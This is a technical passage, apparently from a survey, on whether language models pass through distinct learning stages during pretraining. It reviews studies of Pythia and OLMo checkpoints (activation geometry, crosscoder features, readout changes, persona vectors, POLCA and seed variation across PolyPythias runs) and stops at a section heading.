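Later phases of training can change some behaviours much more than others. OLMo-2 7B's accuracy on school mathematics more than doubled early in midtraining. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had almost no effect on the same model's choice of word forms or on its word vectors. Tuning did help the model with many of the word puzzles, and the tuned model preferred "chair" to "rock". The researchers also list checkpoints from Olmo 3's midtraining and long-context phases but report no separate results for them.

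Models may learn new facts in stages, even late in training. Kendiukhov describes work on continual pretraining, in which developers train a finished model further on new text. The model first formed a rough circuit for each new kind of knowledge, then made that circuit more efficient while keeping its structure. New facts fitted into the model's circuits more easily when they were related to what it had already learned. If pretraining works the same way, a frontier model would go through many small transitions at different times, each affecting only a few kinds of text.

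## Internal changes seen in openly released checkpoints

A behavioural test can show when a model starts giving the right answers but not how it arrives at them. Several groups have therefore examined the spread of the activations, individual features and the final weight matrix in the same public checkpoints. The sharpest changes they found, like most of the behavioural ones, came within the first few billion tokens, but the models kept reorganizing internally long after their scores levelled off.

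### How widely the activations spread

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models of 1 and 7 billion. They ran 15,000 web passages of up to 512 tokens through each checkpoint and recorded the final layer's activations at the last token of each passage. Their first statistic is RankMe, the measure of effective rank that Billa also used. Billa computed it from the activations' singular values, but they used the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which correspond to the squares of the singular values. The two papers' RankMe values therefore aren't interchangeable. If the activations have singular values of 3 and 1, Billa's version gives about 1.75 and theirs about 1.38.

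The second statistic is the decay exponent α, which describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink:

σᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

The tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first when α is 1 and a hundredth when α is 2, so a larger α means the variation is concentrated in fewer directions.

The loss fell almost steadily, but these statistics changed direction twice.

| Phase | RankMe | Decay exponent α | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
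| Warmup | Falls quickly | Rises | Roughly while the learning rate warms up |
| Entropy-seeking | Doubles or triples | Falls | From the low point of RankMe to its peak |
| Compression-seeking | Falls | Rises | After the peak |

Learning-rate warmup lasts 1,430 steps (3 billion tokens) in Pythia and 2,000 steps (8.4 billion tokens) in OLMo-2 7B. The first phase may end before warmup does. In Billa's measurements on Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, RankMe had already recovered by step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). OLMo-2 7B was apparently still in the first phase at step 1,000 (4.2 billion tokens), when it produced repetitive text that ignored the context.

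The phases appeared in intermediate layers as well as the last one, and they persisted when the number, length or source of the passages changed. There may be more than three phases, since Li and colleagues note that OLMo-2 7B may expand and compress again late in pretraining. Tracking RankMe this way across all 1,000 checkpoints of the example run would cost about $2,000.

### Memorization and the three phases

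Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of an ∞-gram model to find out what Pythia learns in each phase. An ∞-gram model looks up the longest stretch of the preceding text that occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 89% of matches were five tokens or shorter, so agreement with the ∞-gram model mostly reflects memory for short sequences.

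In the Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters, this agreement rose during the entropy-seeking phase, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time the agreement levelled off. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short sequences while their representations expand, and learn to use longer context while the representations compress.

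The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, improved steadily through both phases. Question format could explain some of the difference in timing, because SciQ offers four answers to choose from while TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer. Li and colleagues also report that SciQ accuracy is negatively correlated with RankMe in these Pythia models, at −0.64 to −0.89. But accuracy rose both when RankMe was rising and when it was falling, so the sign of the correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase.

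"Compression" also does not mean that the model comes to rely on a few directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variation in the finished Pythia-1B, its SciQ accuracy fell from 84% to 23%, slightly below chance. Accuracy was 85% when they removed only those ten.

Their most useful experiment for interpreting the phases uses a toy model with one linear layer and a linear classifier. It goes through all three phases if some classes are more common than others and the layer has fewer dimensions than there are classes. The model first separates the common classes, and its representations then expand as its predictions for those classes become more confident. When it starts to separate the rare classes, it has no free dimensions left and reuses the existing ones. Each singular value grows in proportion to its size, so the largest grow fastest and RankMe falls.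 The compression phase disappears if the classes are equally common or the layer has enough dimensions.

Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions. But the toy model computes its answer the same way throughout, so a turning point in RankMe can occur without a change in mechanism, as can an S-shaped curve.

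### A sharper change in Pythia-1.4B

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured the activations within each document instead of across many passages. At a given layer, let C be the covariance of the activations of a document's tokens, and let δ be the difference between the document's average activation and the average over 95 other documents. They compute:

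distinguishability = |δ|² / √(tr C²)

dimension = (tr C)² / tr C²

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. High distinguishability means it is easy to tell which document a token came from. The dimension is another count of effective directions. For variances of 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2.

Plotting the two values layer by layer gives each document a path through the network. In eight trained models from five families, the paths entered the same small region within the first few layers and stayed there. In 156 networks with random weights, most paths drifted toward the edges of the plot.

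Song and colleagues then followed 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. Between steps 256 and 512, or 0.54 and 1.07 billion tokens, the share of deep-layer measurements inside the region jumped from almost none to the vast majority. Another statistic changed in the same interval. They model the movement from each layer to the next as:

next movement = a × previous movement + a push that depends on position + noise

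The coefficient a, which they call inertia, is about 0.29 in the untrained networks and about 0 in the trained ones. In Pythia-1.4B, it dropped to nearly 0 between the same two checkpoints.

Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition, which may be too strong. Pythia has no released checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so the change could have taken 10 steps or 250. The share of measurements inside the region could also jump without a sudden underlying change, because the region's border is fixed and a cluster of measurements could move steadily across it. The drop in inertia is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence of a rapid change. Physicists would also expect a phase transition to become sharper in larger systems, which one run of one model cannot show.

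It is also unclear what the model learned at that point. Song and colleagues defined the region by comparing trained networks with untrained ones, so the jump shows that Pythia-1.4B began to resemble a trained model in these two respects. The untrained checkpoint at step 0 was also inside the region, apparently because its paths were only passing through it.

### Following individual features

Geometric statistics reduce a layer to a few numbers, which don't show which concepts the model represents. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find those concepts, but autoencoders trained on different checkpoints learn different lists of features. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list for several checkpoints. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how three models with about 1 billion parameters each learned subject-verb agreement.

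For three checkpoints, a crosscoder works as follows:

1. Run the same text through all three checkpoints and record each token's activations xᶜ at the middle layer, where c stands for the checkpoint.
2. Multiply each checkpoint's activations by its own encoder matrix, add the three results and a constant, and set negative values to zero. This gives one list of feature strengths fᵢ, which all three checkpoints share.
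3. Multiply that list by each checkpoint's own decoder matrix to get a reconstruction x̂ᶜ of its activations.

Training minimizes:

Σ_c |xᶜ − x̂ᶜ|² + Σ_c Σ_i fᵢ |Dᵢᶜ|

The vector Dᵢᶜ is what feature i adds to the reconstruction for checkpoint c. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes using many features at once. If Dᵢᶜ is close to zero at one checkpoint and long at the next, the feature appeared between them.

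Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on 400 million tokens. They could include only a few checkpoints, so they chose them based on accuracy on pairs of sentences that differ in whether the verb agrees with its subject, and on how similar the middle layer's activations were from one checkpoint to another.

| Model | Chosen checkpoints, in tokens | What the two signals showed |
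|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | Accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between the first and third, with a smaller bend at the second |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | Accuracy improved in several steps up to 33 billion, and activations kept changing until 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | Accuracy jumped by 6 billion, by different amounts in different languages, and levelled off after 55 billion |

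The rise in Pythia-1B is the transition used earlier to compare checkpoint suites. The model could handle irregular plural subjects such as "women" by 1 billion tokens, and harder cases, in which a clause with another noun separates the subject from the verb, by 4 billion.

Bayazit and colleagues identified the features that mattered for agreement by estimating how much setting each one to zero would shift the model toward the wrong verb. They then calculated each feature's share at a checkpoint by dividing the size of its effect there by the sum of its effect sizes at all three checkpoints. The table gives these shares for some of Pythia-1B's features.

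| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word or word part "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
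| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Importance generally shifted from features for particular words and word endings to features for grammatical categories. Several of the later features became important after 4 billion tokens, when accuracy had already levelled off, so a benchmark score would not have shown this change.

BLOOM, a multilingual model, showed a similar pattern across languages. At 6 billion tokens it had a feature for main verbs that responded only to English, and the features its languages shared mostly detected punctuation. Later the languages shared more grammatical features. Bayazit and colleagues measured the overlap between the ten most important features for agreement in each language. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens and was much higher at 341 billion, although accuracy was about the same at both points.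 Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, perhaps because their agreement rules are more complex.

These results depend on several approximations. Replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction usually raised the loss by up to 0.2, and by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. The loss of Hoogland and colleagues' small model fell by only 0.18 during its whole third stage, so a crosscoder could miss changes of that size. The effects are gradient-based estimates, and people named the features by reading the text that activated them most. The "man" feature mattered at 1 and 286 billion tokens but hardly at all at 4 billion, a pattern that could be real or come from noise in the estimates.

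### When a model knows more than its outputs show

Accuracy has another weakness as a guide to internal change, because the model's outputs pass through its last weight matrix, the readout. The readout has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores a token by multiplying its row, entry by entry, with the final activations and adding up the products:

score of token v = h · w_v

A change in the score between checkpoints may come from the activations h or the row w_v. For example, after the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scores "is" higher than "are", but multiplying the same activations by the finished model's readout gives "are" the higher score.

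He and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations to separate the information a model encodes from the information it can use. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens), a probe could identify almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural. The model's choice of verb was still at chance, and so was the best result from any intermediate readout. The model had encoded the subject's number but couldn't yet use it to choose a verb. Pythia-1B showed the same kind of gap.

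Replacing an early checkpoint's readout with a later one also improved ordinary prediction. In Pythia-1B, the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss by 1.50 when applied to step-256 activations and by 0.15 when applied to step-512 activations. The result for "The keys to the cabinet" is less certain. The readout from the end of training raised accuracy on similar sentences from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy was only 57% after He and colleagues rotated that readout to align with the earlier one.

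To find when the readout itself changed, they fitted a crosscoder-like dictionary to its rows at 32 checkpoints. They computed six measures of change, such as how far the features' directions rotated, and looked for a period when all six were high. As a control, they shifted each measure in time independently and checked how often an equally strong overlap occurred by chance. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the period from step 512 to 1,600 stood out, with p-values of 0.005, 0.005 and 0.04. In OLMo-2 7B, the strongest overlap was between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or about 38 to 118 billion tokens, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

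The rows also became organized by meaning at about this time. By step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, a simple classifier could use the rows to identify each of 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals. When He and colleagues measured the rows' movement without the dictionary, the largest change came somewhat earlier, by step 256 or 512, so the exact boundaries depend on the measure.

They also tested whether the readout's speed of learning affects these dates, which few studies of public checkpoints can do. They trained 31-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each, changing only the readout's learning rate. The typical feature was strongest at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, at step 64 with the normal rate, and at step 32 with four times the normal rate. With a faster readout, the outputs also caught up sooner with what a probe could find in the activations. The final losses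 differed by no more than 0.06, so a setting with little effect on the finished model can shift the apparent date of a stage. However, they ran each setting only once, and the readout holds about 42% of the weights in these models, compared with 10% in Pythia-1B.

The syntax transition in Pythia-1B is harder to interpret because the readout reorganizes entirely within the period when accuracy rises, between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Some of the rise may therefore come from the readout. The similarity of middle-layer activations doesn't depend on the readout, so there is good reason to use both signals.

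### Character traits in Olmo 3 and Apertus

The study of persona vectors also depends on the model's outputs, because researchers extract each vector from text the model writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous traits in 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they asked the model to continue stories about a character who had the trait and about one who had the opposite trait. Another language model rated the continuations, and the researchers kept those that were coherent and showed the intended trait. The persona vector is the average activation over the continuations that showed the trait minus the average over those that showed its opposite.

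To test a vector v, they added it to the activations h while the model was writing:

h ← h + c · μ · v / |v|

Here μ is the typical activation size at that layer and c sets the strength, so the push is comparable between checkpoints. If the vector represents the trait, the model's text should show more of that trait.

This worked from about 0.22% of the way through pretraining, or 12 to 13 billion tokens. The traits did not appear together. The evil vector was near its full strength by then, while the humorous one had little effect even at the end of pretraining. The directions might form earlier than 0.22%, because checkpoints before that point could not write coherent text in character. Researchers might find them in earlier checkpoints by recording activations on passages written by people, which even an early checkpoint can process.

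The vectors kept changing after they appeared. Their cosine similarity to the final vectors started at about 0.3 and rose steadily through pretraining. Some of that rise is unavoidable, as it was for the word vectors, but the vectors also changed most between neighbouring checkpoints early on, which suggests that their directions were stabilising.

A similarity of 0.3 is low, yet vectors from checkpoints with less than 100 billion tokens of training could steer the finished model, including after its developers had trained it to follow instructions. Successful steering is stronger evidence of continuity than the similarity because it tests the direction's effect on the model. Results for Apertus-8B were broadly similar, though its public checkpoints start too late to check the early date.

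### Cost and the choice of checkpoints

Bayazit and colleagues estimate that a crosscoder for one layer of a 1-billion-parameter model takes 6 hours on an A100 GPU for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. At 4 hours per checkpoint, a crosscoder for all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B would take about 26 days. Its size is a bigger problem, because each checkpoint adds an encoder and a decoder with a total of 67 million weights. A crosscoder for the whole suite would have about 10 billion weights, ten times as many as the model.

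Suppose each layer in the example run is 10,000 units wide and the crosscoder has a million features. Running 400 million tokens through all 1,000 checkpoints would cost about $110,000, which is affordable. But the activations of a single layer would fill 8 petabytes, four times as much as the saved weights, and the crosscoder would have 20 trillion weights. A team would have to choose a few checkpoints, as Bayazit and colleagues did.

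The signals used to choose checkpoints affect what the crosscoder can find. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints where agreement changed, then ranked features by their effect on agreement. If Pythia-1B had reorganized its handling of arithmetic at 100 billion tokens, they would probably have missed it. Their last two checkpoints are 282 billion tokens apart, and the features for prepositions could have become important at any point between them. They acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions.

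He and colleagues show how large this influence can be. In their main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of the readout's features were classified as appearing early and then fading. When they fitted another dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256, the figure was 0.02%.

He and colleagues fitted their dictionary to weights, so they could include 32 checkpoints without processing any text, but their method covers only the readout. Bayazit and colleagues, who used activations, repeated their analysis with pairs of checkpoints and saw the same shift from particular words to grammatical categories, but those pairs came from the checkpoints they had already selected. A useful control would be to train a second crosscoder on checkpoints chosen by spacing alone. If it found just as many features specific to a single checkpoint, the originally selected checkpoints would not mark special boundaries.

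## Do stages stay distinct in large models?

Most of the sharp changes in public checkpoints come within the first few billion tokens, and the curves after that are mostly smooth. One explanation is that a large model learns so many things at overlapping times that no distinct stages remain. Hoogland and colleagues expected this, and it is consistent with Xia and colleagues finding no phase change in the OPT models. The other explanation is that the model still learns each thing abruptly, but averages hide this. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues for the second explanation.

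The two views predict the same smooth average and differ only on what researchers will see when they break that average into its parts. The difference matters to developers because, if all the abrupt changes are small and local, no statistic computed on the whole model will show a stage boundary.

### How abrupt skills add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues made this idea precise in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They proposed that a model's knowledge comes in discrete units, or quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. If the k-th most useful quantum lowers the loss in proportion to k^−(1+a), and the model learns the most useful quanta first, then the loss still to be removed after n quanta is roughly proportional to n^−a. If a is 0.5, learning four times as many quanta halves this remaining loss. A smooth scaling curve can therefore come from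 a long series of small jumps.

A small simulation shows how the jumps disappear during training. Each skill appears instantly at a random point on a logarithmic scale of training tokens. The loss starts at 1 and falls by the same amount with each skill, reaching 0 when all have appeared. For the ten-skill run, the onset times come from the decimals of π: 14%, 15%, 92%, 65%, 35%, 89%, 79%, 32%, 38% and 46% of the way along the scale. For 10,000 skills, the table gives the expected loss, and a random run would typically differ from it by no more than 0.005.

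| Position on the log-token scale | Loss with 10 skills | Loss with 10,000 skills |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.700 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.600 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.500 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.400 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.300 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 0.000 |

With 100 checkpoints and ten skills, the loss drops by 0.1 in ten of the intervals between checkpoints and stays flat in the other 90. With 10,000 skills, about 100 appear in each interval, give or take 10, so the loss falls by 0.010 ± 0.001 every time. But 10,000 skills that each improved gradually over the whole run could produce the same line, so the average loss can't show whether individual skills appear suddenly or gradually.

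The result assumes that the skills are equally useful and that their onset times are independent. A skill 100 times as useful as the others would double the fall in loss during its interval, an increase ten times the normal fluctuation. Induction heads may be such a skill, since they help with almost any text that repeats itself. If 1,000 skills depended on one component and appeared soon after it, the loss would fall by 0.1 at once. A large model can therefore have global stages if a few skills are unusually useful or if many depend on the same component.

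The same arithmetic applies to the local learning coefficient (LLC). If two skills use separate weights and their losses add, their LLCs add too, so the LLC of a model with thousands of such skills would also change smoothly. That would explain why Urdshals and colleagues found smooth LLC curves in all but the smallest Pythia models, though they took no measurements before 4.2 billion tokens of training.

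### Splitting the loss by token and direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for hidden jumps with a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). It follows the loss on individual tokens and divides each token's loss among directions in weight space. They divide it because predicting one token can require several skills. The loss on such tokens, which Michaud and colleagues call polygenic, may fall in several small steps that blur together.

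The method works as follows:

1. At intervals during training, find the direction in which the loss curves most steeply (the top eigenvector of the Hessian), leaving out directions already chosen. Discard any direction along which movement raised the average loss over the run.
2. For each token and each remaining direction b, estimate how much the model's movement along b between two checkpoints changed the loss on that token.
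3. Add up these contributions from the start of training to get a separate loss curve for each token in each direction.
4. Take one direction at a time and discard the tokens whose curve rises overall. Group the others by the shape of their curves, using a clustering algorithm (HDBSCAN) that leaves out tokens that fit no group.

The estimate in the second step is:

contribution ≈ (b · g)(b · Δw) + curvature correction

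Here g is the gradient of the loss on that token and Δw is the change in the weights between the two checkpoints. Suppose a token's gradient has components of 2 and 1 along two directions, and the weights move by −0.10 along the first and +0.15 along the second. Ignoring the correction, the contributions are −0.20 and +0.15. The loss on the token falls by 0.05, but the curve for the first direction falls four times as much.

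The first test used a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the answer's digits by position. Unlike POLCA, it did not separate the digits that require carrying a 1.

For the second test, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. Of 30 directions, 26 lowered the average loss, and 22 of those had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained appositives, noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital". Phrases that only resemble appositives, such as items in a list, formed a separate cluster whose curve moved the opposite way.

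Some of these clusters changed suddenly along their direction while their ordinary loss fell smoothly. Clustering the ordinary loss curves instead revealed breakthroughs only very early in training and identified one fairly simple skill, completing nouns that span several tokens.

"Early" and "late" here refer to positions in a run of only 115 million tokens. Pythia reaches that token count by step 55, before nearly all the transitions in its public checkpoints. The experiment is therefore evidence that averages can hide abrupt changes in a small model near the start of training, but it doesn't show that a large model keeps changing abruptly afterwards.

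### Can the method create breakthroughs?

With enough directions and clusters, some curves will bend sharply by chance. A contribution can also be much larger than the change in the loss, as in the worked example. If a drop along one direction cancels a rise along another, the model may have gained no new ability.

Kangaslahti and colleagues partly tested this on the addition task by changing how they chose the directions. They counted a breakthrough as late if it began after step 1,000, by which point the average loss had levelled off.

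| Directions | Share of carrying digits in the best cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary loss curves) | 51% | 0% |
| Random | 90% | 3% |
| From the Hessian, with checkpoints in shuffled order | 86% | 30% |
| From the Hessian, with checkpoints in training order | 97% | 36% |

Random directions produced few late breakthroughs, so splitting and clustering do not create them automatically. But random directions isolated the carrying skill almost as well as high-curvature directions did, which suggests that the skill does not depend on one special direction. The late timing comes from choosing directions of high curvature. These controls don't show whether breakthroughs really happen along those directions or the choice favours directions in which the weights move erratically.

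The definition of a breakthrough is also loose: the point where a curve accelerates most. Even a nearly straight curve has such a point, so the 36% includes any cluster whose sharpest bend came late, whether or not the bend was abrupt.

The method adds another bias by discarding tokens whose loss rises along a direction. On average, each direction raised the loss on 47% of the tokens in the addition task and 53% in the English one. Even if a direction raised and lowered token losses at random, the remaining tokens would still show falling loss curves.

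The paper reports no comparison with random directions and no count of late breakthroughs for the English model. A better test would be to choose the directions and clusters using half the tokens, then check whether the same kinds of token change at the same time in the other half. Researchers could also apply POLCA to a model known to learn gradually and count the breakthroughs the method reports.

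Kangaslahti and colleagues name two obstacles to using POLCA on larger models: computing Hessian directions and the need for closely spaced checkpoints. They measured every 20 steps on the addition task, while the example run's checkpoints are 270 steps apart. Storing the directions would be manageable. Each has one entry per model weight, so 30 of them would take up 60 terabytes in the example run.

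### Fifty runs of the same models

If stages are real, they should reappear when developers repeat the training. The best evidence comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which trained 45 new Pythia models. With the original model at each size, this gives ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differ in their initial weights and data order.

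The average results were consistent across runs. In nearly every run, accuracy and the linguistic information in the activations began to increase around step 1,000 (2 billion tokens). The linguistic measures had mostly levelled off by step 10,000 (21 billion tokens).

Individual answers repeated much less well. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of models trained with different seeds using Cohen's κ:

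κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between models, measured by κ, peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, probably because all the models were making the same early mistakes, and then settled at about 0.5. When questions have four equally likely answers, two models with a κ of 0.5 give the same answer to 62.5% of them. A stage can therefore appear in every run's average even if the models learn different items.

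A late drop in accuracy also repeated across seeds but did not occur at the largest size, so we can infer little from it about large models. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell in the four smaller models, most of all in the smallest, but not in the 410-million-parameter model. Earlier work that van der Wal and colleagues cite attributes such declines to small models having too few dimensions for their vocabulary.

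They also looked for stages in the weights. They summarised each checkpoint with statistics such as the average size and spread of the weights, then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns every checkpoint to one of a fixed number of states. With five states, the 160-million-parameter model changed state at about 4, 38, 128 and 210 billion tokens. The standard deviation of these dates across seeds was at most 3.4 billion. (These dates follow the paper's table. Its text puts the second and third transitions much earlier.)

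This precision may only mean that the weights drift at the same rate in every run. The researchers fixed the number of states at five, and a model with five states would divide even a steady drift into five pieces. At 410 million parameters, the date of the first transition had a standard deviation of 47 billion tokens, even with two abnormal runs excluded. Timing was least repeatable in this model, the largest, but one size is not enough to establish a trend.

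The two abnormal runs were the only clear outliers among the 50. Both had spikes in loss and sudden drops in accuracy. They entered one state early, never made the next transition that the other eight runs made, and later returned to an earlier state. Their sequence of states differed from normal long before their accuracy fell, but van der Wal and colleagues could reliably predict final accuracy from the state sequence only after 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

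Two outliers in ten runs are compatible with a true outlier rate from 3% to 56%. A team with a single frontier run has no such group of runs to compare it with, so it could confuse faults and stages.

### Noise between checkpoints

Even within one run, benchmark scores go up and down without any lasting change in the model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured this variation at Ai2. They define a benchmark's noise as:

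noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoints' scores / their average

In the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, or 0.6 for the difference between two checkpoints. Among the 999 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints in the example run, the largest rise expected from noise alone would be about 1.9 points. With 30 equally noisy benchmarks, it would be about 2.4. A team should not treat a jump of this size as a stage boundary. The 33-point jump in OLMo-2 7B's mathematics score during midtraining is far too large to be noise of this kind.

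Replacing accuracy with a continuous score raises the signal-to-noise ratio a lot. Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte, which measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer. They defined signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models, divided by the group's average score. For 1-billion-parameter models, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K.

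Choosing which questions to use also helps. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, 16 of the subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the whole set. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

Averaging neighbouring checkpoints made comparisons between models more reliable, at the end of training and partway through. Averaging is less suitable for working out when a stage occurs. Averaging four scores halves the noise if their noise is independent, but in the example run it also spreads an abrupt change over 80 billion tokens.

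### What can replace repeat runs

The usual estimate of variance between n runs divides the sum of the squared deviations from their average by n − 1. With one run, both the sum and the divisor are zero, so the estimate is undefined. More checkpoints or probe data cannot fix this, because they still measure a single run with one set of initial weights and one data order.

Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints of one run also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. A developer can therefore learn which benchmarks are likely to be noisy from one run, without training several. But the comparison doesn't cover when transitions happen, and a run with steady scores could still reach a stage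 much earlier or later than another.

Training smaller sibling runs shows directly how much the dates vary. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens takes about 0.01% of the example run's computation, so ten of them would cost about $17,000. The weak point is extrapolating from these small models to larger ones. If van der Wal and colleagues had stopped at 160 million parameters, they would have seen no outliers and predicted nearly the same timing in every run.

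Resampling the probe data takes almost no extra compute if the team has stored the loss on every token. The team draws 1,000 documents at random from its 1,000, allowing repeats, then recomputes the curve and locates the boundary again. After several hundred repetitions, the spread of the boundary dates indicates how much the boundary depends on particular documents. It doesn't show whether another training run would reach the boundary at the same time.

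Agreement between independent statistics is stronger evidence that something changed in this run, but some agreement will occur by chance. Pythia's training spans about 17 doublings, from step 1 to step 143,000. A boundary placed at random on this logarithmic scale has a 12% chance of falling within a factor of two of a given point, and the chance that at least one of three random boundaries does so is 31%. The statistics also need to be separate. Accuracy and bits per byte on the same questions, for example, both depend on the last weight matrix (the readout).

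### Boundaries in Pythia and OLMo-2

The table lists the dates researchers have found in the two best-studied model families. It includes circuits that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia's attention heads, as van der Wal and colleagues report them, and the end of the learning-rate warmup for comparison.

| Models | Statistic | Change, in billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, several sizes | Preference for correct word forms (Shirin Abkenar and colleagues) | Starts by 0.1, levels off between 1 and 10 |
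| Pythia, 70 million and above | Fit of the word-property regression (Michaelov and colleagues) | Reaches half the variance by 0.13 |
| Pythia-1B | Agreement accuracy and activation similarity (Bayazit and colleagues) | 0.13 to 4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Paths of activations through the layers (Song and colleagues) | 0.54 to 1.07 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Low point and recovery of RankMe (Billa) | Over by 2.1 |
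| Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B | Reorganization of the readout (He and colleagues) | 1.07 to 3.4 |
| Pythia, several sizes | Attention-head circuits (Tigges and colleagues) | 2 to 10 |
| Pythia, 14 to 410 million | Linguistic information in activations (van der Wal and colleagues) | Starts to rise near 2, mostly level by 21 |
| Pythia-160M | States of the weights (van der Wal and colleagues) | 4, 38, 128 and 210 |
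| Pythia, above 70 million | LLC (Urdshals and colleagues) | Smooth from 4.2 to 189 |
| *All Pythia models* | *End of learning-rate warmup* | *3.0* |
| OLMo-2 1B | Probes for moral and grammatical contrasts (*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*) | Reach 70% accuracy between 2.1 and 12.6 |
| OLMo-2 7B | End of the first RankMe phase (Li and colleagues) | After 4.2, near the end of warmup |
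| OLMo-2 7B | Reorganization of the readout (He and colleagues) | 38 to 118, not distinguishable from chance |
| *OLMo-2 7B* | *End of learning-rate warmup* | *8.4* |

In Pythia, the changes in the activations, the readout and agreement accuracy overlap between about 0.5 and 4 billion tokens. The circuits begin to form and linguistic information begins to rise in the same period. This period is the best candidate for a global stage in any public suite, because the measures use different parts of the model and the findings come from several research groups.

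Even so, the coincidence is weaker than it looks from the number of rows. Pythia has only four public checkpoints between 0.5 and 4.2 billion tokens, so changes that happened at different times can easily appear at the same checkpoint. Learning-rate warmup also ends in this period, and all 50 PolyPythias runs used the same schedule, so repeating them with new seeds could not separate the effects of learning from those of warmup.

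Only one experiment directly tests whether the warmup schedule determines when features peak. He and colleagues halved the warmup from 1,430 steps to 715 in one of their 31-million-parameter models, and the typical readout feature still peaked at step 64. This suggests that the schedule did not determine the timing. But quadrupling the readout's learning rate had moved the peak by only one checkpoint, so halving the warmup could have shifted it by too little to detect with checkpoints at steps 32, 64 and 128.

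The OLMo-2 dates do not line up in the same way. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the first RankMe phase ends tens of billions of tokens before the readout appears to reorganize. The readout changes most at a similar fraction of training in both families, roughly 0.4% to 1.1% in Pythia and 1% to 3% in OLMo-2. But the end of the first RankMe phase does not align as a fraction of training, because warmup takes up about 1% of Pythia's training and only 0.2% of OLMo-2 7B's.

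After about 20 billion tokens, no two statistics in the table agree on a boundary in either family. The later boundaries come only from the states of the weights, which may just divide a steady drift into segments, and from a result that could be due to chance. There is currently no good evidence of global stages in the last 99.9% of a pretraining run like the example.

### What would count against discrete stages

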